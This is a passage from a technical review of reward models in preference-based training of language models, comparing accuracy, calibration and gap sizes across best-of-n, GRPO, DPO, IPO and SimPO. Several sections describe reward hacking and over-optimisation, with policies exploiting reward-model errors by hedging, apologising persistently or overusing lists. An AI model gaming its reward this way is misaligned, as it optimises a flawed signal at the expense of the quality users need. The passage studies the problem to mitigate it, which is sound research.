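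The choice of reward model mattered. The best of the nine policies reached an Arena score of 1216, up from 1178 for the original Llama model, but four scored slightly below the original. Pair accuracy on human votes best predicted the final score. Agreement with the overall ranking of chatbots barely predicted it, and among these strong reward models a higher RewardBench score went with a worse policy. The team's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, had a correlation of 0.77 with the final results. With only nine reward models, a conventional 95 percent interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team had compared many measures before singling out accuracy.

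This is the best direct evidence for accuracy as a practical test, but it isn't evidence against calibration. The benchmark includes a Brier score, but Frick and colleagues calculated it against the ranking of chatbots, not votes on individual pairs. More importantly, they used the reward models only to choose which responses went into the training pairs. DPO never received the reward differences, so two reward models that ranked responses in the same order but had very different calibration would have produced identical policies.

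Zeng and colleagues concluded the opposite, that calibration error is a key measure of a reward model. They had reward models pick the best of four responses to each prompt and trained Alpaca, an older chatbot, on the picks. For each of three model sizes, they compared their reweighted reward model with an ordinary one of nearly equal accuracy but worse calibration. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the reweighted model's picks 44 to 45 percent of the time and the other policy 32 to 34 percent of the time. The rest were ties.

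Calibration can't have caused this improvement, because picking the best of four also uses only the order of the scores. Fitting a temperature to the ordinary reward model would have lowered its ECE without changing any of the picks. The reweighted training must have changed the order on prompts that affected the result, in a way that average accuracy didn't reflect. Low calibration error may still be a useful sign that a reward model generalises well, but recalibrating the probabilities after training can't provide the same benefit.

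The newer studies do not settle the question. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on training for future work. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that accuracy is too coarse a measure because errors of the same kind can affect a policy differently, and some even help.

A fair test would need a training method that uses the size of the reward gaps, such as reinforcement learning with a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference policy. But fitting a single temperature would rescale every gap by the same factor, which has the same effect as changing $\beta$. Once the developer has tuned $\beta$, only a correction that changes some gaps relative to others could produce a different policy.

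## Optimising a policy against the reward model

Some training methods use the full size of a reward gap, some use only the relative spacing of scores among responses to the same prompt, and some use only the order of those scores. The method therefore determines which errors in the gaps can harm the policy.

### How much of the gap each procedure uses

Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, uses only the order of the rewards. According to Balashankar and colleagues, it multiplies a response's probability by $n\,u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the share of the policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. With n = 4, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely and one at the median half as likely, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or 10.

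Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and standardises their scores:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Multiplying all the scores for a prompt by ten doesn't change $A_i$, but their relative spacing still matters. Scores of 0, 1 and 5 become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, while scores of 0, 4 and 5 become −1.39, 0.46 and 0.93. The order is the same in both groups, but training discourages the middle response in the first and encourages it in the second.

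Training on the expected reward, with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, uses the full size of the gap. For one prompt, let $Z$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses, and define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the penalised objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

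where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero only when they are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. A reward gap of $g$ between two responses therefore multiplies the odds between them by $e^{g/\beta}$.

If $\beta$ is 1 and the rewards follow the Bradley–Terry model, this factor equals the odds that a person prefers one response to the other. Suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often and 70 percent of people prefer the first. When the trained policy writes one of the two, it writes the first 70 percent of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is about 4,800, and the trained policy almost never writes the response that 30 percent of people prefer.

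| Procedure | Changes to one prompt's scores that leave the result the same |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Any increasing function |
| Standardised scores in GRPO | Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number |
| Expected reward with a penalty | Adding a constant |

### The case for getting only the order right

If developers only need the correct order, which Sun and colleagues call order consistency, they can drop the Bradley–Terry formula. Annotators don't have to follow a known link function either, as long as they label pairs correctly more often when the true difference is larger.

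The paper proves that a reward model that agrees with nearly all the labels also puts most pairs in their true order. This guarantee is weak in practice. Agreement with 99.75 percent of the labels guarantees the correct order for at most 80 percent of pairs. No model could agree with that many labels in data like InstructGPT's, where two annotators agree only 73 percent of the time.

The experiments are more persuasive. Sun and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier that takes a single response and predicts whether it won its comparison. The reward is the predicted log-odds of winning. If response A beats response B in 90 percent of comparisons, the classifier gives A log-odds of 2.2 and B log-odds of −2.2. The order is right, but the gap of 4.4 is twice the Bradley–Terry gap, and the logistic function would convert it to a win rate of 98.8 percent instead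 of 90 percent.

The team compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two Anthropic datasets. An existing reward model simulated the annotators, with error rates from 5 to 38 percent. Each newly trained reward model picked its highest-scoring response out of 500, and the team scored the picks with the reward model that had supplied the labels. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

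This is good evidence that a developer can pick well among finished responses without the Bradley–Terry formula. But best-of-500 depends only on the order of the scores, so the experiment could not have detected any harm from score differences of the wrong size. The researchers chose this test partly because reinforcement learning in all 12,000 setups would have taken too much compute.

### A safe answer and a gamble

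The order of the responses' rewards is enough if the policy can write the highest-scoring response every time, but not if training has to choose between habits that each produce a mixture of responses. Suppose a user describes some symptoms. A cautious habit always produces an answer worth 5. A bold habit of guessing a diagnosis produces an answer worth 9 half the time and 0 the other half. The policy can't identify the correct guesses in advance, so it can't produce only those.

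The bold habit has an average value of 4.5 and the cautious habit has a value of 5, so a reward model that gives the true values rewards the cautious habit more on average. A second reward model that gives the square of each value still ranks all three answers correctly, but its average reward is 40.5 for the bold habit and 25 for the cautious one. Training against it therefore produces a model that guesses.

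Trade-offs between prompts can reverse in the same way. Suppose a change to the policy raises the value of three answers from 1 to 2 and lowers the value of a fourth from 8 to 4. The total value falls by 1. If the reward model gives the square root of each value, the total reward rises by about 0.4, so training favours the change. These rewards rank every pair of responses correctly, even across prompts, so they fully satisfy Sun and colleagues' condition.

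Sun and colleagues also tested labels that compare responses to different prompts. These labels improved the picks, mostly when the responses to each prompt were similar to one another. In principle, they could also reveal trade-offs. If people rank the accurate medical answer first, the correctly spelled text second, the misspelled text third and the dangerous advice last, the medical correction must be worth more than the spelling correction, because both versions of the text fall between the two medical answers. As with graded labels, the ranking doesn't show how much more. Real annotators may also struggle to compare answers to unrelated questions, whereas a simulated annotator only has to compare two scores.

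### Rewards based on the chance of beating a reference response

A developer who trains on expected reward has to decide which increasing function of the scores to use, and using the raw scores is also a choice. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a function from an explicit goal. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Let $P$ be the probability of this. They want the trained policy to write each response in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,P^{1/\beta}$, so that good responses become more common. Comparing this with the formula for $\pi^*$ shows that the reward must be $\log P$, which under the Bradley–Terry model is

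$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference response's score. This is the centred log-sigmoid. It relies on the probability reading, because it treats the gap as the log-odds of a preference.

The transformation matters most for responses that are already good. Suppose one response beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. With $\beta = 1$, the raw scores multiply the odds of the second response against the first by 10, while the transformed scores multiply them by only 1.01. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues argue that people would barely notice the difference between the two responses and that the reward model probably can't detect it reliably. For responses far below the reference, the transformed reward rises almost as fast as the raw score, so training concentrates on the worst responses.

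Subtracting the reference score, or centring, is essential before applying the log-sigmoid because the zero point of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary for each prompt. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change the raw objective's solution, but without centring it would push nearly all the scores onto the flat part of the log-sigmoid. In one set of tests, the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw reward, and centring alone made no difference.

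The method can also combine several reward models. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good on both measures is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so a developer can add the transformed rewards. Suppose one response beats the reference 90 percent of the time on each measure, and another does so 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. Their raw log-odds both sum to 4.4, but the sum of the transformed rewards is higher for the first response, because its probability of being good on both measures is 0.81, compared with 0.45 for the second. The independence assumption is questionable when the same person makes both judgments, since someone who dislikes a response's tone may mark it down on both measures.

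The team trained a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpfulness, the reference score was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the prompt. For harmlessness, the reference response was a variation of "I can't answer that". Policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates than those trained on the raw reward at every distance from the starting model, whether a larger reward model or a larger version of PaLM 2 was used to judge the responses. They were also less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional, two shortcuts that the reward models overrated.

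Adding the transformed rewards also beat a weighted sum of raw rewards in best-of-n selection. An increasing transformation of a single reward can't change which response best-of-n selects, so this gain must come from how the two rewards combine.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, later proposed using the probability itself, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, as the reward instead of its logarithm. The average reward is then the predicted share of votes the policy would win against the reference responses. This reward stays between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid has no lower bound. The probability therefore gives almost no incentive to improve a response with a 1 percent chance of winning, while the log-sigmoid gives its strongest incentive for such responses.

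The experiment compared several rewards by training a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO. The table gives the trained model's length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardised by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
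| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% |

The differences are very large, partly because of the settings. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.005. In a separate test with the raw reward, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward but improved the win rate, as did a fixed ceiling on the reward. The comparison therefore mainly shows which rewards remain usable when little else restrains training.

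The sigmoid also had limited effect on the best policy each run produced. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, which gave a developer more time to stop training. The advantage was smaller with GRPO, which lacks PPO's critic. The critic is an extra network that predicts future rewards, and it becomes unstable when rewards are very large. Fu and colleagues conclude that an important part of the sigmoid's benefit comes from stabilising the critic. That is a good practical reason to use the sigmoid, but it isn't evidence that a response's chance of winning a vote measures its value.

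### Rewards based on ranks

A developer who trusts only the order of the scores can replace each score with its rank before training. Balashankar and colleagues do this with the "calibrated reward" from the previous section, which is the share of reference responses that a response beats. They estimate it from 100 samples per training prompt, apply a second function to it that suits how the finished model will be used, and train with the usual penalty.

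The choice of this function depends on whether a gamble is acceptable. If a system samples four answers to the question about symptoms and a reliable judge keeps the best, the bold habit averages 8.4 and the cautious one still averages 5. If an attacker samples four answers and uses the worst, the bold habit averages only 0.6. For best-of-4 selection, Balashankar and colleagues use the reward $e^{10u}$, where $u$ is the rank. Rising from the 90th to the 99th percentile then adds more reward than rising from the bottom to the 90th. For an attacker who uses the worst of four answers, they use $-e^{-10u}$, which mostly rewards avoiding very bad responses.

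They could choose these functions without training a language model each time because, under mild assumptions, the predicted win rate and the distance from the reference policy depend only on the function and $\beta$. When they trained language models, best-of-4 win rates were up to 3 percentage points higher than the best existing method's on helpfulness and up to 8 points higher on summaries. Against attackers who use the worst of four answers, the gain was up to 5 points. Without the second function, the method had about the same ordinary win rate as GRPO, which is unsurprising because both methods put every prompt's scores on a common scale.

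Averaging ranks still treats equal rises in rank as equally valuable. That is correct if the aim is to beat the reference policy as often as possible, but not if the aim is to produce the most value.

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to generative reward models, language models that read two responses and write a judgment about which is better. The reward normally comes from the probability the model gives to the word that names the winner. If the model reasons first, that probability often approaches certainty. *RRC* instead counts a response's wins, either against the policy's other responses to the same prompt or against a fixed set of responses from a reference policy.

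The paper requires a reward to preserve order and its differences to be proportional to differences in quality. Win counts generally don't meet the second requirement, although the paper argues that they meet both. If three answers are almost equally good and a fourth is terrible, a consistent ranking gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. The best and third-best answers are then further apart in reward than the third-best and the terrible one. Counting wins against eight fixed opponents can help, since the three good answers may each beat all eight while the terrible one beats none.

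The results are still encouraging. With an eight-billion-parameter reward model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.8 percent using word probabilities to 39.4 percent using wins over fixed opponents, and to 41.3 percent when a majority vote of eight judgments decided each comparison. Some of the gain may come from using more judgments per response. The word-probability baseline is also a poor test of the probability reading, because a probability that collapses after reasoning isn't a good estimate of how people's votes would split.

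### Why an accurate reward model can lead to slow training

Gap sizes also affect how quickly a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of the reward across the policy's own responses to a prompt. This variance is half the average squared reward gap between two randomly drawn responses. If it is small, training hardly changes the policy, even when the reward model ranks every response correctly.

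The reason is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number for each response. The slope of the average reward in that number is

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big),$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. With two equally likely responses and a gap of 2, the slope for the better one is 0.5. With a gap of 0.02, it is 0.005. Razin and colleagues prove for language models in general that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

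The main experiment used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The team trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and built a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale, then used each reward model to train a policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The sixth model ranked every pair of the policy's responses correctly, but its scores had a variance of only 0.11. The other five ranked between 59 and 66 percent of the pairs correctly and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The true reward rose much more slowly when the policy was trained with the sixth model than with the others.

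Across the six models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. Six models are too few to estimate these correlations reliably, particularly since the team built one of them to be accurate and slow. For the first few passes, training on some less accurate models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, this advantage faded as the true reward levelled off or sometimes fell.

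This is a strong argument against the rank-only reading for reinforcement learning, but not for best-of-n, where Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. The argument also doesn't show that large gaps are correct. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, training against the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in that model's own reward, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the best policies.

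### Gaps between equally good responses

High variance is harmful if it comes from differences that don't matter. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers, since Djokovic won the men's singles and Farah won the men's doubles. The Skywork reward model scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, slightly higher than Farah.

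A reward model is oversensitive when it gives equally good responses different scores. Benchmarks rarely detect this because nearly all their pairs have one better response. A reward model can rank every such pair correctly and still be oversensitive, and a policy can then learn to exploit the differences in score.

Standardising the scores makes the problem worse. If four equally good answers score 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03, GRPO turns the scores into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same values it would give for 0, 100, 200 and 300. Under the probability reading, a gap of 0.01 correctly means an almost even split, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that information.

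Viswanathan and colleagues address this by giving such responses the same reward. They score each response several times while randomly switching off 2 percent of the reward model's units, and use the variation to estimate how uncertain the score is. They then group responses whose scores are probably within a tolerance of each other, and give the groups rewards of 0, 1, 2 and so on. For Skywork, they used 13 handwritten prompts to choose a tolerance of 10 points.

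One experiment tested whether grouping prevents exploitation, using a reward model trained on a mixture of two preferences. In 80 percent of the pairs, the preferred response followed the user's instructions better. In the other 20 percent, the responses were equally correct and the preferred one used more hedging words, such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores hedged more and more, and eventually followed instructions less well. Grouping limited the hedging and preserved how well the policy followed instructions.

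Grouping gave an improvement of more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, which covered four real reward models, three test sets and two penalty strengths. The researchers report no significant losses, but each average came from only three runs, and some varied widely. In one case the average score on a mathematics test fell from 51.6 to 33.4 percent because a single run failed. The method therefore looks promising, but it does not yet look like a safe replacement for raw scores.

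Grouping also discards the size of the differences between responses. Neighbouring groups always differ by 1, whether responses in the higher group are only slightly better or avoid dangerous advice given in the lower one. Viswanathan and colleagues answer the argument about variance by saying that the source of the variance matters more than its amount. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' theorem, which describes how fast a policy moves, not whether it moves in a useful direction.

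### When large gaps are errors

Because the best policy depends exponentially on reward, rare errors in the reward model can dominate its output. Suppose all of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model scores one in every 10,000 of them 1 point too high. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of these responses by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so they make up 69 percent of the trained policy's output. The error would barely affect the results of a test on the reference policy's responses, because only 0.01 percent of them are scored wrongly.

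This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls. Zhao attributes this to a difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimised policy's responses. The more strongly a developer optimises, the more often the policy writes responses unlike any that people have judged. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The policy apologised persistently, its reward rose and training collapsed. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained against visual reward models, uses the exponential form to predict which outcomes optimisation will amplify.

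The three readings lead to different remedies. On the probability reading, a developer should cap the reward, because a gap of 10 would mean that 99.995 percent of people prefer the response, and hardly any dataset could support this. The centred log-sigmoid caps it automatically. Suppose the ordinary responses in the example have the same reward as the reference response. Overrating the rare responses can then raise their transformed reward by at most log 2. This multiplies their odds by at most 1,024, so they make up no more than 9 percent of the output. With the actual error of 1 point, they make up 0.4 percent.

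Capping reward scores limits the damage, but the wrong responses still get rewarded. In Viswanathan and colleagues' experiment, clipping extreme scores worked well when hedging accounted for 10 percent of the preference pairs but failed badly at 20 percent. On the strength reading, a cap also discards real differences in value, because a response that avoids a fatal mistake may deserve a much higher score than one that makes it.

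Penalising uncertainty is more attractive on the strength reading, because it keeps large gaps that have good evidence behind them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three rules for combining the scores of several reward models: take the mean, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose three models score one response 8, 2 and 2, and another response 3, 3 and 3. The first response ranks higher by the mean (4 to 3), but the second ranks higher by the lowest score (3 to 2) and by the mean minus half the variance (3 to 0). These rules offer little protection if all the reward models learned the same mistake from the same data.

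Another way to use uncertainty is to adjust the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, advises a stronger penalty where the reward model's uncertainty is high and a weaker one where it is low. In the earlier example, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 reduces the effect of the 1-point error from a factor of 22,000 to a factor of 2.7. The survey distinguishes randomness in the data from uncertainty in the reward model's estimates, and only the second makes the predicted gap unreliable. For example, if people split 70 to 30 on a familiar question, the model can predict that split with little uncertainty.

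On the rank-only reading, the size of a score is arbitrary, so a large score is no reason to distrust a response. The only relevant errors are wrong rankings, and a developer can find them only by asking people to compare the optimised policy's responses. New labels are useful on the other readings too, because neither a cap nor an uncertainty penalty adds information about which response is better.

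Razin and colleagues' experiment shows how much the source of the labels can matter. The reward model they trained entirely on the policy's own responses ranked 66.0 percent of that policy's response pairs correctly, compared with 58.7 percent for the one they trained only on an existing dataset. On pairs from the existing dataset, the first model scored 63.0 percent and the second 76.2 percent. A developer who tested only on that dataset would have picked the reward model that was worse for this policy. The advantage of labelling the policy's own responses is temporary, because further training changes what the policy writes.

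## Reward differences when the policy is trained directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method in several of the earlier experiments, has no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and Lambert still lists direct methods among the main stages of training in the November 2026 edition of the textbook. DPO still has a reward gap, which anyone can calculate from the policy's own probabilities.

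### From the best policy to an implicit reward

The derivation starts from the best policy under the penalised objective, which multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log Z + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Nobody can calculate $Z$ in practice, because it is an average over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another:

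$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta h, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues wrote the reward difference between two responses in terms of the best policy, put it into the Bradley–Terry loss, and replaced the unknown best policy with the one they were training. For a preferred response $y_1$ and a rejected response $y_2$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. The implicit reward of a response is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and $\beta h$ is the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$.

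Suppose the reference policy generates the preferred response with probability 0.02 and the rejected one with probability 0.04. After some training, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02. The odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have tripled, so $h$ is log 3, or 1.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit reward gap is 0.11, which predicts that 52.7 percent of people would choose the preferred response.

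Rafailov and colleagues prove that every Bradley–Terry reward can be written in this form, up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The form also fixes that constant, so an implicit reward of zero means that the policy is exactly as likely to write the response as the reference policy is. If all the reference policy's answers to a prompt are bad, training can still give the least bad ones a positive reward, so a positive reward doesn't mean that a response is good.

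In the two-stage method, a developer can fit the reward model to votes and choose $\beta$ later. DPO fits the votes by changing the policy itself, so the same reward gap describes both the votes and the change in the policy. A 70 percent vote corresponds to a gap of 0.85. Because the gap equals $\beta h$, fitting that vote requires $h$ to be 0.85 when $\beta$ is 1 and 8.5 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

The sign of the gap is also easy to misread. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a positive gap only means that the policy has raised the probability of one response relative to the other, compared with the reference policy. If the first response's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0005 and the second's falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the gap is positive even though both responses have become less likely and the policy still writes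 the second 20 times as often as the first.

In the original experiments, people preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts 58 percent of the time when comparing them with summaries from a policy trained with PPO. So the derivation led to a method that worked, at least on models with up to six billion parameters.

### When everyone prefers the same response

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) object in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO's penalty has no effect when a preference is unanimous. The log-odds are then infinite and stay infinite when divided by $\beta$, so the best policy never produces the losing response, however large $\beta$ is.

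People rarely all prefer the same response, but votes in a dataset are often unanimous because each pair gets so few of them. A pair with a single vote always looks unanimous. Even with three votes per pair, if 80 percent of people prefer a response, there is a 51 percent chance that all three votes go to it.

The problem appeared in an experiment with three possible answers and one comparison for each pair. DPO moved all the probability to the unbeaten answer at every value of $\beta$ tested.

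Their remedy starts from a more general objective. The policy $\pi$ writes a response $y$, a fixed policy $\mu$ writes a competitor $y'$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If $\Psi$ gives the log-odds and people follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best policy is the same as for DPO and for the two-stage method. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead leave the probability as it is, so $\Psi(q) = q$. They call this identity preference optimisation (IPO). The reward of a response is then its average vote share against competitors from $\mu$, which is its Borda count if $\mu$ writes all responses equally often.

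At the optimum, $h$ is the difference between two responses' average vote shares, divided by $\beta$. If there are only two responses, $\mu$ writes them equally often and a share $p$ of people prefer the first, this becomes

$$h = \frac{p - \tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

For each label, the training loss is the squared difference between $h$ and $1/(2\beta)$, where $h$ is calculated as preferred minus rejected. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $h$ is instead calculated as first response minus second, each label favouring the first response pulls $h$ towards 5 and each label favouring the second pulls it towards −5. When 70% of labels favour the first response, $h$ settles at the weighted average, which is 2.

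The table gives both methods' targets for $\beta = 0.1$ and the factor by which the trained policy multiplies the odds between the two responses.

| Vote share | $h$ under DPO | Change in odds | $h$ under IPO | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8.5 | 4,800 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 | 55 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.9 | 134 |

Some of the difference is only in units. For nearly even votes, DPO's target is about four times IPO's, so a developer could make the two methods agree there by using a $\beta$ of 0.025 for IPO. The IPO targets in the table would then be 8, 16 and 19.6. The remaining difference is that IPO's target can never exceed $1/(2\beta)$, whereas DPO's has no limit.

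DPO fits the reward gap to the log-odds of the vote, which matches the probability reading. But the gap also determines how far the policy moves, so DPO treats the log-odds as a measure of value too. IPO needs no link function, and each extra percentage point of the vote raises its target by the same amount. Neither method measures strength of preference. The spelling and medical corrections both get 98 percent of the votes, so both have a target of 38.9 under DPO and 4.8 under IPO.

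IPO also shares a weakness of the Borda count. In Xing's example of limited attention, IPO's target for A against B is −0.27 when $\beta = 0.1$, so IPO lowers A relative to B even though the majority prefers A.

If all pairs appear equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in the same order as their average win rates, so DPO and IPO should agree on which responses to raise most. They disagreed in one of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' examples. Of its four responses, A beats B 99 percent of the time but loses to the other two, and D beats each of the others 75 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, IPO chose D but DPO chose A, and the researchers attribute DPO's choice to A's 99 percent win rate against B. However, A wins only 50 percent of the time on average and D wins 75 percent, so with equally frequent pairs DPO's exact optimum also favours D. The choice of A must have another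 cause, such as an uneven sample or unfinished training.

### Replies on behalf of DPO

A developer who has several votes per pair can train DPO on soft labels, so that the target is infinite only if all the votes agree. For single votes, label smoothing also gives a finite target, which again depends on $\beta$. With a smoothed label of 0.9, the target $h$ is 22 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 2.2 when $\beta$ is 1. Both methods work in principle, but at the usual small values of $\beta$, reaching the finite target still requires an enormous change in the policy.

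Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can also limit overfitting. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair's influence on each training step is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta h)$. This weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as the gap $\beta h$ grows from 0 to 2.2, so the gap widens more and more slowly. But with early stopping, the length of training determines how far the policy moves, which $\beta$ was supposed to control.

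A third reply is that a real language model can't fit each pair separately, so conflicting votes on similar pairs limit the reward differences. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that separate reward models benefit from this kind of underfitting and that DPO loses it. But they also prove that the two methods have the same exact optimum whenever a finite one exists, even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Whether a policy overfits more than a reward model is therefore an empirical question.

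Wills and colleagues prove that more model capacity can remove the DPO error caused by an inflexible model, but not the error caused by inconsistent loops of votes, which no single reward can reproduce. IPO always has an exact solution because its targets are differences between averages, but it isn't designed to reproduce each pair's vote share.

The best practical comparison favours DPO over IPO. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tuned both methods on four starting models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each pair in the training data had one winner, the case that should hurt DPO most. On AlpacaEval 2, after adjustment for length, the DPO policies won 15.1, 26.8, 18.2 and 40.3 percent of comparisons, against 11.8, 20.3, 14.4 and 35.6 percent for the IPO policies. The objection holds at the exact optimum, but ordinary training apparently stops well short of it.

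### Response length and SimPO

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. As Khorasani and colleagues note, this makes implicit reward gaps depend on length. Suppose training makes every token 2 percent more likely in both a 50-token response and a 500-token response. The shorter response gains 1.0 in log probability and the longer one gains 9.9. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the longer response's implicit reward is 0.89 higher, which predicts that 71 percent of people prefer it.

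SimPO, Meng and colleagues' own method, scores a response by its average log probability per token:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. It uses no reference policy. The loss is $-\log\sigma(d - \gamma)$, where $d$ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's and $\gamma$ is a margin that is the same for every pair. The researchers recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. If $\beta$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 1, the preferred response reaches the margin when its average log probability per token is 0.5 higher, so that its typical token is about 1.65 times as likely.

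Part of the motivation is that a policy generates text from its own probabilities, not from their ratio to a reference policy's. Among the training pairs that a DPO policy ranked correctly by implicit reward, almost half were ranked the other way by average log probability. This is a mismatch if the aim is to make the preferred text more likely than the rejected text, but it isn't an error on the probability reading, which only requires the reward difference to match the votes.

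The penalty in the original objective applies to the probability of the whole response, so a score divided by length no longer corresponds to the best policy under that objective. SimPO has no explicit penalty, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that this could in principle lead to reward hacking, although they saw no collapse with proper tuning.

The SimPO experiments suggest that dividing by response length matters more than the margin. With one starting model, SimPO won 21.5 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Setting the margin to zero reduced this to 16.8 percent, and removing the division by length reduced it to 11.9 percent. Without that division, the policy's average log probability had a rank correlation of 0.82 with response length, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

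As the margin grew, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but the win rate rose and then fell, so the margin needs tuning.

SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.8 to 6.4 points with all four starting models. But when Khorasani and colleagues tested both on AlpacaEval with a different judge, SimPO won 15.3 percent of comparisons and plain DPO won 16.4 percent.

### How well implicit rewards rank responses

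A developer can use a DPO policy as a reward model by calculating its implicit rewards for new responses. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO policies used this way with ordinary reward models, which output a separate score. In each comparison, both had the same starting model, training pairs and loss. The table gives average accuracy after training on UltraFeedback for six starting models with one to eight billion parameters.

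| Test pairs | Separate score | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same responses, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
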